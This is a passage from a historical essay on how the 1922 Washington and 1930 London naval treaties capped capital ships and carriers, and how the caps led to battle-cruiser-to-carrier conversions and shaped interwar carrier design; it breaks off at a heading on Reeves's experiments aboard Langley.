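# How the Washington and London naval treaties redirected military innovation

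## What did the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limit, and why did the powers agree?

In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the London Naval Treaty of 1930, the five leading naval powers, the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy, agreed to limit the warships they built. The Washington treaty capped battleships and aircraft carriers. The London treaty extended a freeze on new battleships and capped the cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the three largest navies. Both lapsed at the end of 1936. While the treaties were in force, navies put money and engineers into the ships, aircraft and equipment that were still permitted. The treaties are therefore a well-documented case of what happens to weapons development when governments cap one part of it.

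Both treaties centred on the capital ship, which in practice meant a battleship or a battle cruiser. A battleship carried the heaviest guns and thickest armour afloat, while a battle cruiser had guns of similar size but less armour, to make it faster.

### The building race of 1916 to 1921

The race started in the United States. In 1916, with Europe at war, Congress approved ten new battleships and six battle cruisers. President Woodrow Wilson wanted "incomparably the greatest navy in the world" (quoted in The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*) and refused to cut the programme after the armistice. He reasoned that America would have to protect itself if it stayed outside the League of Nations, so it could either join or arm. America did not join, and Warren Harding, who succeeded Wilson in 1921, also came into office promising a big navy.

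Japan's admirals saw the American ships as a threat to their position in East Asia. They responded with the "eight-eight" programme of eight modern battleships and eight modern battle cruisers, which the Japanese parliament funded in 1920. Britain had ended the war with the world's strongest fleet, but many of its ships were nearly obsolete. In 1921 the Admiralty planned four G3 battle cruisers and four N3 battleships. Britain and Japan were still formal allies at the time.

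All this came during a slump. Japan's naval budget rose from about 85 million yen in 1915 to about 484 million in 1921, almost a third of the national budget, in a year when the economy shrank by an estimated 8 per cent or more. Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, who had won approval for the programme as navy minister, complained that national wealth had not grown as fast as naval spending and said, "I am at my wit's end." The British economy contracted by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and even conservative newspapers that normally backed the navy demanded cuts. The prime minister, David Lloyd George, had talked of pawning his shirt before he would let America dominate the seas, but in December 1920 he privately warned colleagues that a race would put Britain up against "the greatest resources in the world".

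The Americans could best afford the naval race, but their Congress forced a halt. Senator William Borah had fought to keep the country out of the League, and he wanted to prove Wilson wrong about the consequences of staying out. Congress overwhelmingly passed his resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to negotiate reductions. Harding sent the invitations without much faith in them. According to The National Interest, Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, who sat on the American delegation, did not believe Britain or Japan would accept the American offer, and valued it as a way to blame them for failure. Harding told a friendly journalist that if the others refused, the United States would race.

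### Hughes's proposal

The conference opened in Washington on 12 November 1921. The delegates expected Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, to give a speech of welcome, but he instead named the ships he wanted scrapped, including some of theirs.

The Senate printed the speech and the full plan as Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). Hughes argued that the competition had to be stopped rather than regulated, because "One program inevitably leads to another". He proposed that the three big navies abandon every capital ship they were building or planning, scrap many older ones, and start no replacements for at least ten years. The ratio between the fleets would be based on their existing strength. Capital ship tonnage would measure that strength, and each power would be allowed smaller warships in proportion to it.

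The United States offered to give up the most new construction. It would abandon fifteen unfinished ships totaling 618,000 tons, on which it had already spent more than $330 million, and give up 227,740 tons of older battleships. Britain would drop its four new battle cruisers, and Japan most of its eight-eight fleet. An Associated Press report in The Tampa Times put the total for the three navies at 66 ships and 1,878,043 tons.

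Hughes also proposed limits on ships other than capital ships. Britain and the United States could each have 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, against 270,000 for Japan; 90,000 tons of submarines, against 54,000; and 80,000 tons of aircraft carriers, against 48,000. He proposed no limit on naval aircraft because, according to a note to the plan, navies could readily adapt certain types of commercial aircraft, which made a limit seem impracticable.

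The conference dropped most of these further caps that winter. It gave up on total limits for cruisers, destroyers and submarines because the British wanted far more cruisers than the Americans, to guard the empire's sea routes, and the French wanted submarines. It kept a cap on carriers but raised it by more than two-thirds. Hughes had chosen capital ships as the yardstick on the understanding that the rest of each fleet would stay in proportion to them, but the final treaty did not hold cruisers, destroyers or submarines to that proportion.

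### What the 1922 treaty limited

The treaty worked by two kinds of cap. A total limit held down the combined tonnage a navy could own in one class of ship. A unit limit held down the size and the guns of any single ship. The official British print, UK Treaty Series' *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), gives these figures:

| | Capital ships | Aircraft carriers | All other warships |
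|---|---|---|---|
| United States, total tons | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| British Empire, total tons | 525,000 | 135,000 | no limit |
| Japan, total tons | 315,000 | 81,000 | no limit |
| France, total tons | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |
| Italy, total tons | 175,000 | 60,000 | no limit |
| Largest single ship, tons | 35,000 | 27,000 (or two of up to 33,000) | 10,000 |
| Largest gun | 16-inch | 8-inch | 8-inch |

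The Washington treaty's definitions determined which ships counted toward its tonnage caps. For new ships, a capital ship was any warship, other than a carrier, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun above 8 inches. A cruiser of exactly 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns was therefore not a capital ship, and the treaty did not limit total cruiser tonnage. An aircraft carrier was a warship of more than 10,000 tons whose "specific and exclusive purpose" was to carry aircraft, and which aircraft could both leave and land on. A smaller flat-decked ship did not count toward the carrier cap. Each power could build its two permitted 33,000-ton carriers from capital ships otherwise due for scrapping.

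The treaty's capital ship totals allowed for fifteen ships of the maximum 35,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy. These totals described the fleets planned for 1942, when the treaty's timetable would have replaced every old ship. Until then, each navy kept a list of named ships. Britain began with 22 ships totaling 580,450 tons, the United States with 18 totaling 500,650, and Japan with 10 totaling 301,320. The British and American battle fleets were therefore not due to be exactly equal until 1942.

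A limit in tons requires an agreed way to weigh ships, since a warship is far heavier with full fuel tanks than with empty ones. The obvious measure, as Naval Gazing (2018) explains, would have included some fraction of the fuel, water, ammunition and provisions on board, but the Americans objected. The delegates settled on "standard displacement", which meant the weight of the ship complete, crewed and ready for sea, with all her ammunition, stores and drinking water, but without fuel or reserve water for the boilers. Fuel for a long voyage did not count against the limit, which suited a navy that might have to fight across the Pacific. The new measure applied only to new ships, and existing ones kept the tonnage their own navies had given them, so the opening totals for Britain, America and Japan are not quite comparable.

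Each government also had to tell the others which capital ships and carriers it was going to replace, and give each new ship's keel-laying and completion dates, displacement and main dimensions. The treaty did not provide for inspectors to check this information.

### Building, rebuilding, bases and the way out

Four further rules shaped what the navies did next.

The ban on new capital ships ran for ten years from the day of Hughes's speech, and contemporaries called it the naval holiday, or battleship holiday. Britain could still build two new battleships of 35,000 tons, and the United States could finish two already under construction. France and Italy, whose fleets had fallen behind during the war, could each begin 35,000 tons of new capital ships in 1927 and again in 1929. Apart from these exceptions, the navies, particularly the three largest, had to rely on their 1922 battleships for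 a decade or more.

Navies could have got round this by rebuilding their old ships, so the treaty restricted that as well. They could add up to 3,000 tons to each retained capital ship or carrier, but only to protect it against air and submarine attack. They used this allowance for thicker decks against bombs and for "bulges", extra compartments along the outside of the hull that absorbed the explosion of a torpedo. With a few exceptions, mainly for France and Italy, they could not change the side armour or the number, calibre and general mounting of the main guns. The rule reflects the delegates' view, already held in 1922, that aircraft and submarines were the threats against which ageing battleships would need more protection.

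Under Article XIX, the non-fortification clause, the United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases in listed Pacific territories, or to add to the repair facilities and coast defences there. The freeze covered the American territories of Guam, the Philippines and the Aleutians, but not Hawaii. It also covered Hong Kong and British island possessions east of the 110th meridian, except Australia, New Zealand and the islands off Canada. Singapore lies west of that line, so Britain could still build there. Japan accepted the freeze in the Kuriles, the Bonins, the Ryukyus, Formosa and the Pescadores, but not in its home islands.

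The Washington treaty bound its five parties until at least 31 December 1936. Any one of them could end it for all five by giving two years' notice. A power that wanted to leave at the first opportunity therefore had to give notice by the end of 1934, which would give its rivals two years to prepare.

### Why the powers accepted

Britain gave up the most in prestige. Its fleet at sea was larger than the American one, and British governments had treated naval superiority as a necessity for generations. But 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021) argues that in a continued race the Royal Navy could have finished third, behind the United States and Japan, whereas Hughes was offering equality. The failure to cap cruisers also made the deal easier for Britain to accept, since it relied on them more than the other two did.

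France had asked for 350,000 tons of capital ships, twice what it got, and accepted the lower figure only after the conference had left the total tonnage of cruisers and submarines unlimited. Italy had strong reason to sign because the treaty granted it equality with France. Britain needed both countries to sign so that it would not be the only European power under restraint. When France ratified the treaty in 1923, it attached a declaration that the ratios did not reflect the importance of each country's maritime interests and that nobody could extend them to other classes of ship.

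Japan's agreement is the hardest to explain, because its navy wanted 70 per cent of American strength. Its planners expected to fight in the western Pacific, near their own bases, and calculated that they needed at least that ratio to win there. They also hoped to meet the American fleet in two halves, first the ships from the Pacific and then those from the Atlantic. If each half had a strength of 5, a Japanese fleet of 7 would fight the first battle at 7 to 5, with a decent chance of having enough left for the second. A fleet of 6 would fight it at 6 to 5. According to 1914-1918-online, American planners had made much the same calculation, and they held out for 60 per cent because of it.

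The American and Japanese delegations disagreed about Japan's existing relative strength. The Japanese put the ratio of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5, but Hughes counted work already done on unfinished ships, of which the United States had fifteen.

Katō, who led the Japanese delegation, accepted the 60 per cent ratio over the protests of the naval officers he had brought. Money was a large part of the reason. Japan could not afford to keep building at the pace of 1921, and the fixed ratio was likely to be better than any it could maintain in an open race. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* adds that the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, which made it less of a threat to Japan. Katō also thought that avoiding war with America was the core of national defence, and that a treaty served this aim better than eight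 more battleships.

In return, he got the non-fortification clause and permission to keep the battleship *Mutsu*. Hughes could easily concede the clause because he did not expect Congress to pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime. The *Mutsu* was a new ship that Hughes had wanted to scrap and that the Japanese public, including schoolchildren, had helped to pay for. A press cable of 14 December 1921, preserved in Papers Past's *Disarmament*, reports that Japan had accepted the ratio and that the Americans had agreed to let it keep the ship. Japan scrapped the older *Settsu* instead, and Britain and the United States each got two extra modern ships to balance the *Mutsu*. The treaty also set the tonnage ceilings 5 per cent above those in Hughes's plan, which The Spectator (1921) gave as 500,000 tons for Britain and America and 300,000 for Japan.

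American codebreakers read the Japanese delegation's telegrams throughout the Washington conference. According to NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021), this helped Hughes's team press Japan down to its minimum position. However, *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference* (Markle, 1985) finds that the messages mostly confirmed what Hughes had already decided.

1914-1918-online describes the American proposal as harshest on Japan, while The National Interest argues that Japan left Washington in a strong strategic position. The second view seems more accurate for the treaty as signed, because it takes into account the treaty's restrictions on bases. The 70 per cent figure was an estimate of what Japan needed near home, and a larger American fleet would have struggled to use its full strength there with nowhere new to refit west of Hawaii. Many Japanese officers never accepted this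 reasoning. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, thought war with America was inevitable and wanted Japan to prepare fully for it, and officers who shared his view still opposed the ratio when the powers met again in London.

### The London treaty of 1930

The London conference met shortly before the ten-year holiday was due to end. In Article 1 of the new treaty, as reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the parties agreed to give up their right to begin replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936. This extended the holiday from ten years to fifteen for the United States, Britain and Japan. Those three countries also accepted total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, the classes on which the Washington conference had failed to agree. France and Italy did not accept those limits.

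The main dates run as follows:

- 12 November 1921: Hughes presents his plan in Washington, and the ten-year holiday counts from this day.
- December 1921: Japan accepts the 60 per cent ratio and keeps the *Mutsu*.
- 6 February 1922: The five powers sign the Washington treaty.
- 17 August 1923: They deposit their ratifications, and the treaty takes effect.
- April 1930: The powers sign the London treaty.
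- October 1934: President Franklin Roosevelt sends his delegate back to London for preliminary talks with Britain and Japan, under a letter of guidance quoted in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Great Britain (Bingham)*.
- December 1934: Japan gives notice that it will end the Washington treaty.
- December 1935: A second London conference opens.
- March 1936: Britain, the United States and France sign a second London treaty, without Japan or Italy.
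- 31 December 1936: The Washington treaty and the 1930 limits expire.

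## How did battle cruisers due for scrapping become aircraft carriers?

The Washington treaty required the United States, Britain and Japan to dispose of every capital ship that was not on their lists of ships to keep. American and Japanese yards had to abandon huge hulls, some about a third complete. But Article IX allowed each navy to finish two of the condemned ships as aircraft carriers. The American *Lexington* and *Saratoga* and the Japanese *Akagi* and *Kaga* were completed under this provision, and they were the largest carriers in the world when they entered service.

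### What Article IX allowed

Article IX allowed the two carriers to be up to 33,000 tons each, instead of the usual 27,000, if they fit within the navy's total carrier tonnage. The navy could use finished or unfinished hulls for them in order "to effect economy", according to the official text in the UK Treaty Series. Article XIII forbade any other conversion of a ship due for scrapping into a warship.

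Two 33,000-ton ships would take up just under half of the American or British carrier allowance, but about four-fifths of Japan's. France and Italy could not have built two, since 66,000 tons was more than either country's total allowance.

Article IX also limited carriers' guns. A carrier of more than 27,000 tons could have eight heavy guns of up to 8 inches, while a smaller one could have ten. Naval Gazing explains that the delegates set these limits to prevent anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

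Once the treaty took effect, each navy had six months to disable its condemned ships by removing the guns, the ammunition and either the side armour or the engines. It then had another year to sink them, break them up or turn them into targets.

The naval committee at Washington settled the carrier totals on 30 December 1921. Papers Past's *Washington Conference*, a press report of the session, describes the delegates' requests. Admiral Katō wanted three ships for Japan, totalling 81,000 tons. Admiral de Bon wanted three for France, two for European waters and one for the colonies, where the French thought aircraft would be useful for policing. Admiral Acton said the tonnage on offer would give Italy only one carrier, and asked for double so that one could always be in service. (Italy got more than double the original offer but completed no carriers while the treaty was in force.) Lord Lee,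 for Britain, stressed that carriers were still experimental.

Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the U.S. assistant secretary of the navy, proposed the 33,000-ton exception. It suited the U.S. Navy best, because the unfinished American battle cruisers were too big to become 27,000-ton carriers.

### *Lexington* and *Saratoga*

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* belonged to a class of six battle cruisers from the 1916 programme. NavSource's *USS Lexington (CC 1)* lists the original design as a 43,500-ton ship with eight 16-inch guns and a speed of 35 knots. Builders laid the first keels only in mid-1920, and by February 1922 the two ships were between a quarter and a third complete, depending on how completion was measured. The other four were less complete.

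By then the navy wanted large carriers. The Naval Historical Center's *Aircraft Carrier Preliminary Design Drawings* reproduces five American designs from November 1920 to September 1921, all for ships built as carriers from the keel up. Congress had not funded any of them. The smallest was 25,500 tons, and the last two were 39,000 tons with a speed of 34 knots.

It is less certain whether the navy had considered converting battle cruisers before the conference. Navypedia dates the first conversion studies to early 1921 and suggests the navy already considered the ships obsolescent by then. History of War's *Lexington class battlecruisers* gives the same date, but the two accounts are similar enough that they may share a source. The only conversion in the Naval Historical Center's set of drawings dates from after the treaty, but the set has just nine carrier drawings and is hardly a complete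 record.

The pace of events in 1922 also suggests that the navy had done some work in advance. The powers signed the treaty on 6 February. The navy stopped work on the battle cruisers two days later, according to MaritimeQuest's *Lexington Class Aircraft Carriers Class Overview*. On 17 February the General Board, the panel of senior officers that advised on ship design, issued its requirements for a converted carrier. The preliminary plan, reproduced in Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2* (2008), is dated 18 February. Producing such a plan in a day would have been difficult without earlier studies.

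The planned ship would be 850 feet long at the waterline, carry eight 8-inch guns and reach 34 knots. It would displace 33,000 tons by the treaty's measure, or 38,830 by the older American one, which included some of the fuel. This was almost exactly the size and speed of the carriers the navy had designed in 1921, so Article IX let the Americans use an existing hull to build roughly the carrier they wanted.

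The main argument for using the existing hulls was cost. Warship Projects' *Washington Cherry Trees I./ Part 3* (2017) puts the estimates at $27 million for a new carrier and $22 million for a conversion. The conversion estimate excluded about $6.7 million already spent on each hull, which would have raised the total to about $29 million, slightly more than a new ship. But that money had been spent whether or not the navy converted the ships, so $22 million was the right figure for the decision. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* were the obvious choices because they were the furthest advanced and needed the least new work.

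The estimates proved far too low, and the ships eventually cost about $45 million each. The expected saving of about $5 million a ship was small compared with this error. The overrun doesn't show that conversion was the wrong choice, since a new carrier of the same size might have gone over budget by as much.

The navy still had to persuade Congress. The House Committee on Naval Affairs' *Statement of Hon. Theodore Roosevelt, Assistant Secretary of the Navy* (1922) covers hearings on the conversions on 20 and 21 February. One witness was Rear Admiral William Moffett, head of the navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics. He wanted the country to build its full carrier allowance, and warned that it would otherwise have a second-best navy, with "about the same value as a second-best poker hand" (Patriots Point, *USS Lexington, CV-2, Commissioned 1927*). A photograph of 8 March, held by NAVSEA, the navy's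 ship engineering command, shows Moffett and three congressmen standing behind two admirals with a model of the battle cruiser, and a model of the carrier in front of them.

On 1 July 1922 the navy formally reordered the two ships as carriers. It cancelled the other four in August 1923, the month the treaty took effect. According to the Naval Historical Center, it scrapped them on the building ways.

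The designers kept the hull, the engines and much of the torpedo protection, but left out the 16-inch guns, their turrets and the heavy armour around them. In their place they put a hangar 424 feet long and 20 feet high, the largest enclosed space on any ship of the time, and above it a wooden flight deck 866 feet long. Two lifts carried aircraft between the hangar and the deck. The bridge and an enormous funnel went on the starboard edge to leave the deck clear. Some of the side compartments that protected the ship against torpedoes held petrol for the aircraft.

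Both carriers entered service late in 1927. Each had room for 78 aircraft and reached 34.5 knots on trials the following year. They also weighed more than 33,000 tons, which the navy justified with a doubtful reading of the treaty's allowance for rebuilding old ships.

### *Akagi*, *Amagi* and *Kaga*

Japan chose to convert two battle cruisers of about 41,000 tons, *Akagi* at Kure and *Amagi* at Yokosuka. Both were fast designs already under construction when the conference met. As in America, conversion salvaged part of a programme that the treaty had cancelled.

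On 1 September 1923, two weeks after the treaty took effect, the Great Kantō earthquake struck the Tokyo region. It damaged *Amagi* so badly on her slipway that the navy gave her up and looked for another hull. The best one available was *Kaga*, a battleship launched in November 1921 that was waiting to be scrapped.

The treaty's scrapping list named both *Amagi* and *Kaga*, so Japan could substitute *Kaga* for *Amagi* without asking permission. In December 1923 it decided to convert *Kaga*, shortly before the six months allowed for disabling condemned ships ran out in February 1924.

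*Kaga* was a poorer starting point. She was about 75 feet shorter than *Akagi* and, having been designed as a battleship, had less powerful engines. *Akagi* could make about 32 knots when she was finished in 1927, compared with about 27 for *Kaga* in 1928. Because of the earthquake, the fleet had to operate with this slower carrier for years.

Japan declared both ships at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary limit for a carrier. On paper, it therefore needed Article IX only for permission to reuse the hulls, not for the 33,000-ton exception. At the lower tonnage, the treaty also allowed each ship ten heavy guns, while the heavier American ships could have only eight. Japan fitted all ten. Cho (2017), in *International Relations, New Technology, and Adaptation of the Military Innovation*, traces the Japanese navy's belief in big ships and big guns to its victory over Russia at Tsushima in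 1905. Given this history, it is unsurprising that the navy wanted its first large carriers to be able to fight other ships with guns.

### The British and French conversions

Britain had only just ordered its four new battle cruisers when the conference met, so it had no half-built ones worth saving. The treaty listed the four as "building or projected". The Admiralty instead converted *Courageous* and *Glorious*, which had served in the First World War. They were odd ships, with four 15-inch guns each, very thin armour and a speed of more than 30 knots. The navy had called them large light cruisers, and by the 1920s it had little use for them in that form.

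The treaty was vague about the status of these British ships. Their 15-inch guns would ordinarily have made them capital ships, and Article II would have required their disposal because they were not on the list of ships Britain could keep. But the British scrapping list did not name them. Article IX allowed their conversion if they counted as condemned ships, and nothing in the treaty prevented it if they did not. As carriers they displaced 22,500 tons each, well below the ordinary limit.

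Dockyards began converting *Courageous* and *Glorious* in 1924 and finished them in 1928 and 1930 respectively. The treaty gave the British navy another reason to turn warships into carriers, which it had already been doing for several years. The navy had given *Furious*, a near-sister of the two, a flight deck during the war and had begun a full reconstruction in 1921, before the conference opened.

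The French *Béarn* was begun as a battleship in 1914. The war stopped work on her, and in 1920 French pilots practised landing on a temporary platform on her unfinished hull. Article II's order to scrap unlisted ships applied only to the United States, Britain and Japan, so *Béarn* was never a condemned ship under Article IX. However, France had agreed to abandon its capital ship programme and could not finish her as a battleship, so it completed her as a carrier in 1927. She had a battleship's hull and could make only about 21 knots.

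### What a long, fast hull made possible

Three much smaller carriers were in service while these conversions were under way. The American *Langley* had been a collier, which carried coal for the fleet. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the navy was about to retire her when naval aviators asked for a ship on which to demonstrate their claims. The Japanese *Hōshō* and the British *Hermes* were built as carriers. The figures below are for the ships as first completed and use the official tonnages. The aircraft numbers are approximate because navies kept changing how they stowed the planes.

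| Ship | Origin | Completed | Standard displacement, tons | Speed, knots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | Battle cruisers | 1927 | 33,000 | 33–34 | 78 |
| *Akagi* | Battle cruiser | 1927 | 26,900 | 32 | 60 |
| *Kaga* | Battleship | 1928 | 26,900 | 27 | 60 |
| *Courageous*, *Glorious* | Large light cruisers | 1928, 1930 | 22,500 | 30 | 48 |
| *Béarn* | Battleship | 1927 | 22,100 | 21 | up to 40 |
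| *Langley* | Collier | 1922 | 11,500 | 15 | about 12, later over 30 |
| *Hōshō* | New carrier | 1922 | 7,500 | 25 | about 15 |
| *Hermes* | New carrier | 1924 | 10,900 | 25 | about 20 |

The big ships' greater advantages over the small ones came from speed and length. They carried only a few more aircraft for their weight, with about 2.4 per thousand tons on *Lexington* and about 2 on *Hōshō*.

An aircraft takes off when air moves over its wings fast enough, and a carrier steaming into the wind provides part of that airflow. Suppose an aircraft needs 60 knots to fly and there is no wind. It must gain 45 knots under its own power on *Langley*, steaming at 15 knots, but only 27 on *Lexington*, steaming at 33. If it accelerates at a steady rate, the length of its run is proportional to the square of the speed it must gain, so its run on *Lexington* is (27/45)², or 36 per cent, of its run on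 *Langley*. *Lexington* also had a much longer deck. Her crew could therefore launch heavier aircraft with more fuel and bombs, or leave other aircraft parked behind those taking off.

A carrier also needed speed to stay with the fleet. It had to turn into the wind to launch or recover aircraft, whichever way the other ships were going, and then catch up. *Langley* was slower than even the battleships and could not easily catch up. After she joined the Battle Fleet in November 1924, Commander Chester Nimitz persuaded his admiral, Samuel Robison, to try a circular formation, so that she could turn without losing the protection of her escorts. According to the U.S. Navy, the trials went so well that Robison urged the navy to speed up work on *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

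The American designers made high speed a condition of the conversion. Installing half the engine power would have brought the ships much closer to the treaty weight but slowed them by about 7 knots, and the navy refused. *Lexington* and *Saratoga* could outrun any battleship of their time, which let them operate away from the battle line, as they did in the fleet's exercises from 1929.

### What the conversions did badly

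The USS Midway Museum's *The Lexington and Saratoga* calls the ships' origin as battle cruisers a mixed blessing. Compared with the new carrier the navy had considered, the converted ship had better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs, but it had 16 per cent less hangar space and was half a knot slower. Its hull also narrowed towards the stern, where landing pilots wanted the deck to be widest.

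The bridge, funnel and 8-inch gun turrets stood on the starboard side, and their weight would have made the ship lean. To balance them, the crew had to keep about 1,300 tons of fuel oil, almost a fifth of the fuel on board, unburned in the port tanks.

The 8-inch guns were of little use. The Bureau of Construction and Repair, which designed the ships, doubted in 1922 that aircraft alone were enough to arm a warship. The doubt was reasonable, since aircraft were then feeble and could not fly in bad weather or fight at night, when an enemy cruiser might get close. But the turrets stood on the starboard edge of the flight deck, and the blast from firing to port would probably have damaged the deck. The navy planned in 1940 to replace the 8-inch guns with anti-aircraft guns and removed them early in 1942.

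*Akagi* and *Kaga* each had three flight decks, stepped at the bow. The long top deck was for landing and for heavier aircraft, and fighters were meant to take off straight from the hangars through the lower openings while other aircraft landed above. Gun turrets and the bridge took up most of the middle deck, which was too short to be useful. The bottom deck worked for the light aircraft of the 1920s but not for the heavier ones that followed. *Courageous* and *Glorious* had a single lower take-off deck at the bow, which also became useless as aircraft grew heavier.

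*Kaga* also had long funnel ducts running aft along both sides of the hull, which overheated the cabins beside them and sent hot, disturbed air across the path of landing aircraft. Japan rebuilt her in 1934 and 1935, and *Akagi* between 1935 and 1938. The yards removed the lower flight decks, extended the top one the full length of the ship and enlarged the hangars, giving each carrier room for more than 80 aircraft.

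## How did the cap on total carrier tonnage shape later carriers and naval aviation?

*Lexington* and *Saratoga* took up 66,000 of the 135,000 tons of carriers the Washington treaty allowed the United States. Every other American carrier had to fit into the remaining 69,000 tons while the limits lasted. Japan had only 27,200 tons left after *Akagi* and *Kaga*. But the treaty did not limit aircraft, so a navy could still strengthen its air arm by buying better planes and operating more of them from each ship.

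### How the Americans divided 69,000 tons

The U.S. Navy first considered small ships for its next carriers. Shipscribe reproduces two of its design studies, one from 1923 for a 13,000-ton, 28-knot carrier and one from 1925 for a 10,000-ton, 30-knot carrier. The 10,000-ton ship would have been just small enough not to count towards the allowance. The navy built neither. In 1927 the General Board recommended building one 13,800-ton carrier a year for five years, which would have used exactly 69,000 tons.

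Cost was one reason for the small design. A 13,800-ton ship was expected to cost less than half as much as either of the two conversions (Alvey, *Fleet Carrier in Name or Fact?*, 2023). Congress authorised just one, *Ranger*, in February 1929. It was the first American ship built as a carrier from the keel up, and it entered service in June 1934.

Small carriers also spread the risk. *First Carrier to the Fleet* (Bamford, 2022) quotes Captain W. C. Gherardi on the dangers of using *Langley* to attack. He thought a single "well-placed bomb under the great deck" would put a carrier out of a campaign. A fleet with two carriers would lose half its flight decks to such a bomb, while a fleet with seven would lose a seventh.

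Smaller ships also have more deck area per ton. If ships have the same proportions, deck area grows with the square of their length and weight with the cube. Dividing a fixed tonnage among *n* ships therefore gives a total deck area proportional to the cube root of *n*. By this rule, five ships have about 19 per cent more total deck area than three ships of the same combined weight.

But other features of a carrier are harder to shrink. A torpedo carries the same charge whatever ship it hits, so a small hull needs side compartments as deep as a large one's, and they take up a larger share of its width. A short hull also needs more power per ton to reach a given speed, and it pitches more in a swell, so flying becomes dangerous in milder seas.

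*Ranger* had all of these problems. She could make about 29 knots, at least four fewer than *Lexington*, and had little protection. Her designers dropped the planned catapults and torpedo storage, but she still grew to about 14,500 tons. Navypedia describes her as unsuccessful because her small size and badly placed lifts hampered flying and she handled heavy seas poorly.

Alvey disputes the common claim among historians that the navy thought *Ranger* unfit to fight in the Pacific, where she never saw combat. He finds that much of the case rests on histories that cite one another and on a single letter from 1931, and notes that other front-line ships shared each of her faults. *Wasp*, for example, was no faster or better protected. In March 1945 Admiral Nimitz ordered that *Ranger* be ready for emergency combat. This is good evidence that the navy thought she could fight if necessary, but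 it doesn't show that the navy would have built her that way without the cap.

The next two carriers, *Yorktown* and *Enterprise*, were much larger, at about 20,000 tons each. Builders laid *Yorktown*'s keel in May 1934, a few weeks before *Ranger* entered service, so *Ranger*'s performance at sea can't have prompted the change. By then the navy had exercised with *Lexington* and *Saratoga* for five years. The new design had most of their speed and, unlike *Ranger*, substantial protection against torpedoes.

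After *Ranger*, the navy had about 54,500 tons left. It could have built four more ships of nearly her size or three of about 18,000 tons. It chose to build two of about 20,000 tons and sized *Wasp* to fit the remainder. The table uses official tonnages and approximate aircraft numbers.

| Ship | Entered service | Tons | Allowance left | Speed, knots | Aircraft | Aircraft per 1,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
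| *Lexington*, *Saratoga* | 1927 | 33,000 each | 69,000 | 33–34 | 78 each | 2.4 |
| *Ranger* | 1934 | 14,500 | 54,500 | 29 | 76 | 5.2 |
| *Yorktown*, *Enterprise* | 1937, 1938 | 19,800 each | 14,900 | 32–33 | 90 each | 4.5 |
| *Wasp* | 1940 | 14,700 | 200 | 29–30 | 76 | 5.2 |

The cap left no room for *Langley*. The Washington treaty classed carriers already built or under construction in November 1921 as experimental, so a navy could replace them at any age. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Covered Wagon*, Congress required the US Navy in 1934 to count *Langley* towards the carrier total. The navy removed the forward third of her flight deck and converted her to a seaplane tender, finishing the work in February 1937.

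When the limits no longer applied, the navy designed the *Essex* class at about 27,000 tons, so the cap had probably restricted the size of the *Yorktowns* as well as *Ranger*.

### *Ryūjō* and the 10,000-ton gap

Japan's remaining 27,200 tons were enough for one more carrier the size of *Akagi*. The navy tried to get an extra ship without using any of this allowance by laying down *Ryūjō* in 1929. At about 8,000 tons, the ship was below the treaty's 10,000-ton threshold, so it didn't count as a carrier.

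The London treaty of April 1930 ended the exemption before *Ryūjō* was finished. It redefined a carrier as any surface warship, "whatever its displacement", designed specifically and exclusively to carry aircraft and able to launch and land them. *Ryūjō* now counted against Japan's 81,000-ton limit, which the treaty left unchanged.

The original design of *Ryūjō* had a single hangar for about 24 aircraft. During construction, the navy decided that this was too few and added a second hangar on top, raising the capacity to about 48. The change made a small, narrow ship top-heavy. In March 1934, less than a year after *Ryūjō* entered service, the Japanese torpedo boat *Tomozuru* capsized in a storm, and the navy began checking the stability of its other ships. It widened the hull of *Ryūjō* with bulges, added ballast and removed some of the guns. A typhoon in 1935 then showed that the bow was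 too low, and the navy raised it by a deck. After this work the ship displaced more than 10,000 tons, exceeding the weight limit that had kept it small.

Even so, *Ryūjō* was useful against merchant shipping. In April 1942, she raided the Bay of Bengal with six cruisers and four destroyers, and Alvey cites the operation to show how efficiently such a force could clear merchant ships from a sea. She did less well against other carriers, and aircraft from *Saratoga* sank her that August.

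Japan also planned its next two carriers to use up its remaining tonnage. It declared *Ryūjō* at 7,100 tons, which left 20,100 if it retired the small, experimental *Hōshō*. The navy initially divided this equally between *Sōryū* and *Hiryū*, at 10,050 tons each. It redesigned *Sōryū* after the *Tomozuru* accident and completed her in 1937 at nearly 16,000 tons. *Hiryū* followed in 1939 at more than 17,000 tons. Both could reach 34 knots and operate about 60 aircraft. They were among the best Japanese carriers of the war, but only because the navy had abandoned the planned weight. The limits had expired by the time either ship was finished, and Japan never had to give up *Hōshō*.

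The London treaty closed the gap for small carriers but opened another by allowing each navy to fit flight decks to up to a quarter of its cruiser tonnage without counting those ships as carriers. For the United States this came to about 80,000 tons, more than it had left for carriers after the conversions. The General Board pursued a "flying-deck cruiser", with guns forward and a flight deck aft. In *Agents of Innovation*, a U.S. Naval Institute interview, the historian John Kuehn presents the project as an example of how the treaties encouraged new ideas about naval aviation. The project shows that designers looked for categories the treaties left open, but the navy never built the ship, so there is little evidence of whether it would have worked.

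### Reeves's experiments on *Langley*

The Americans' biggest gain in aircraft per ton came from a change in procedure on their oldest carrier.

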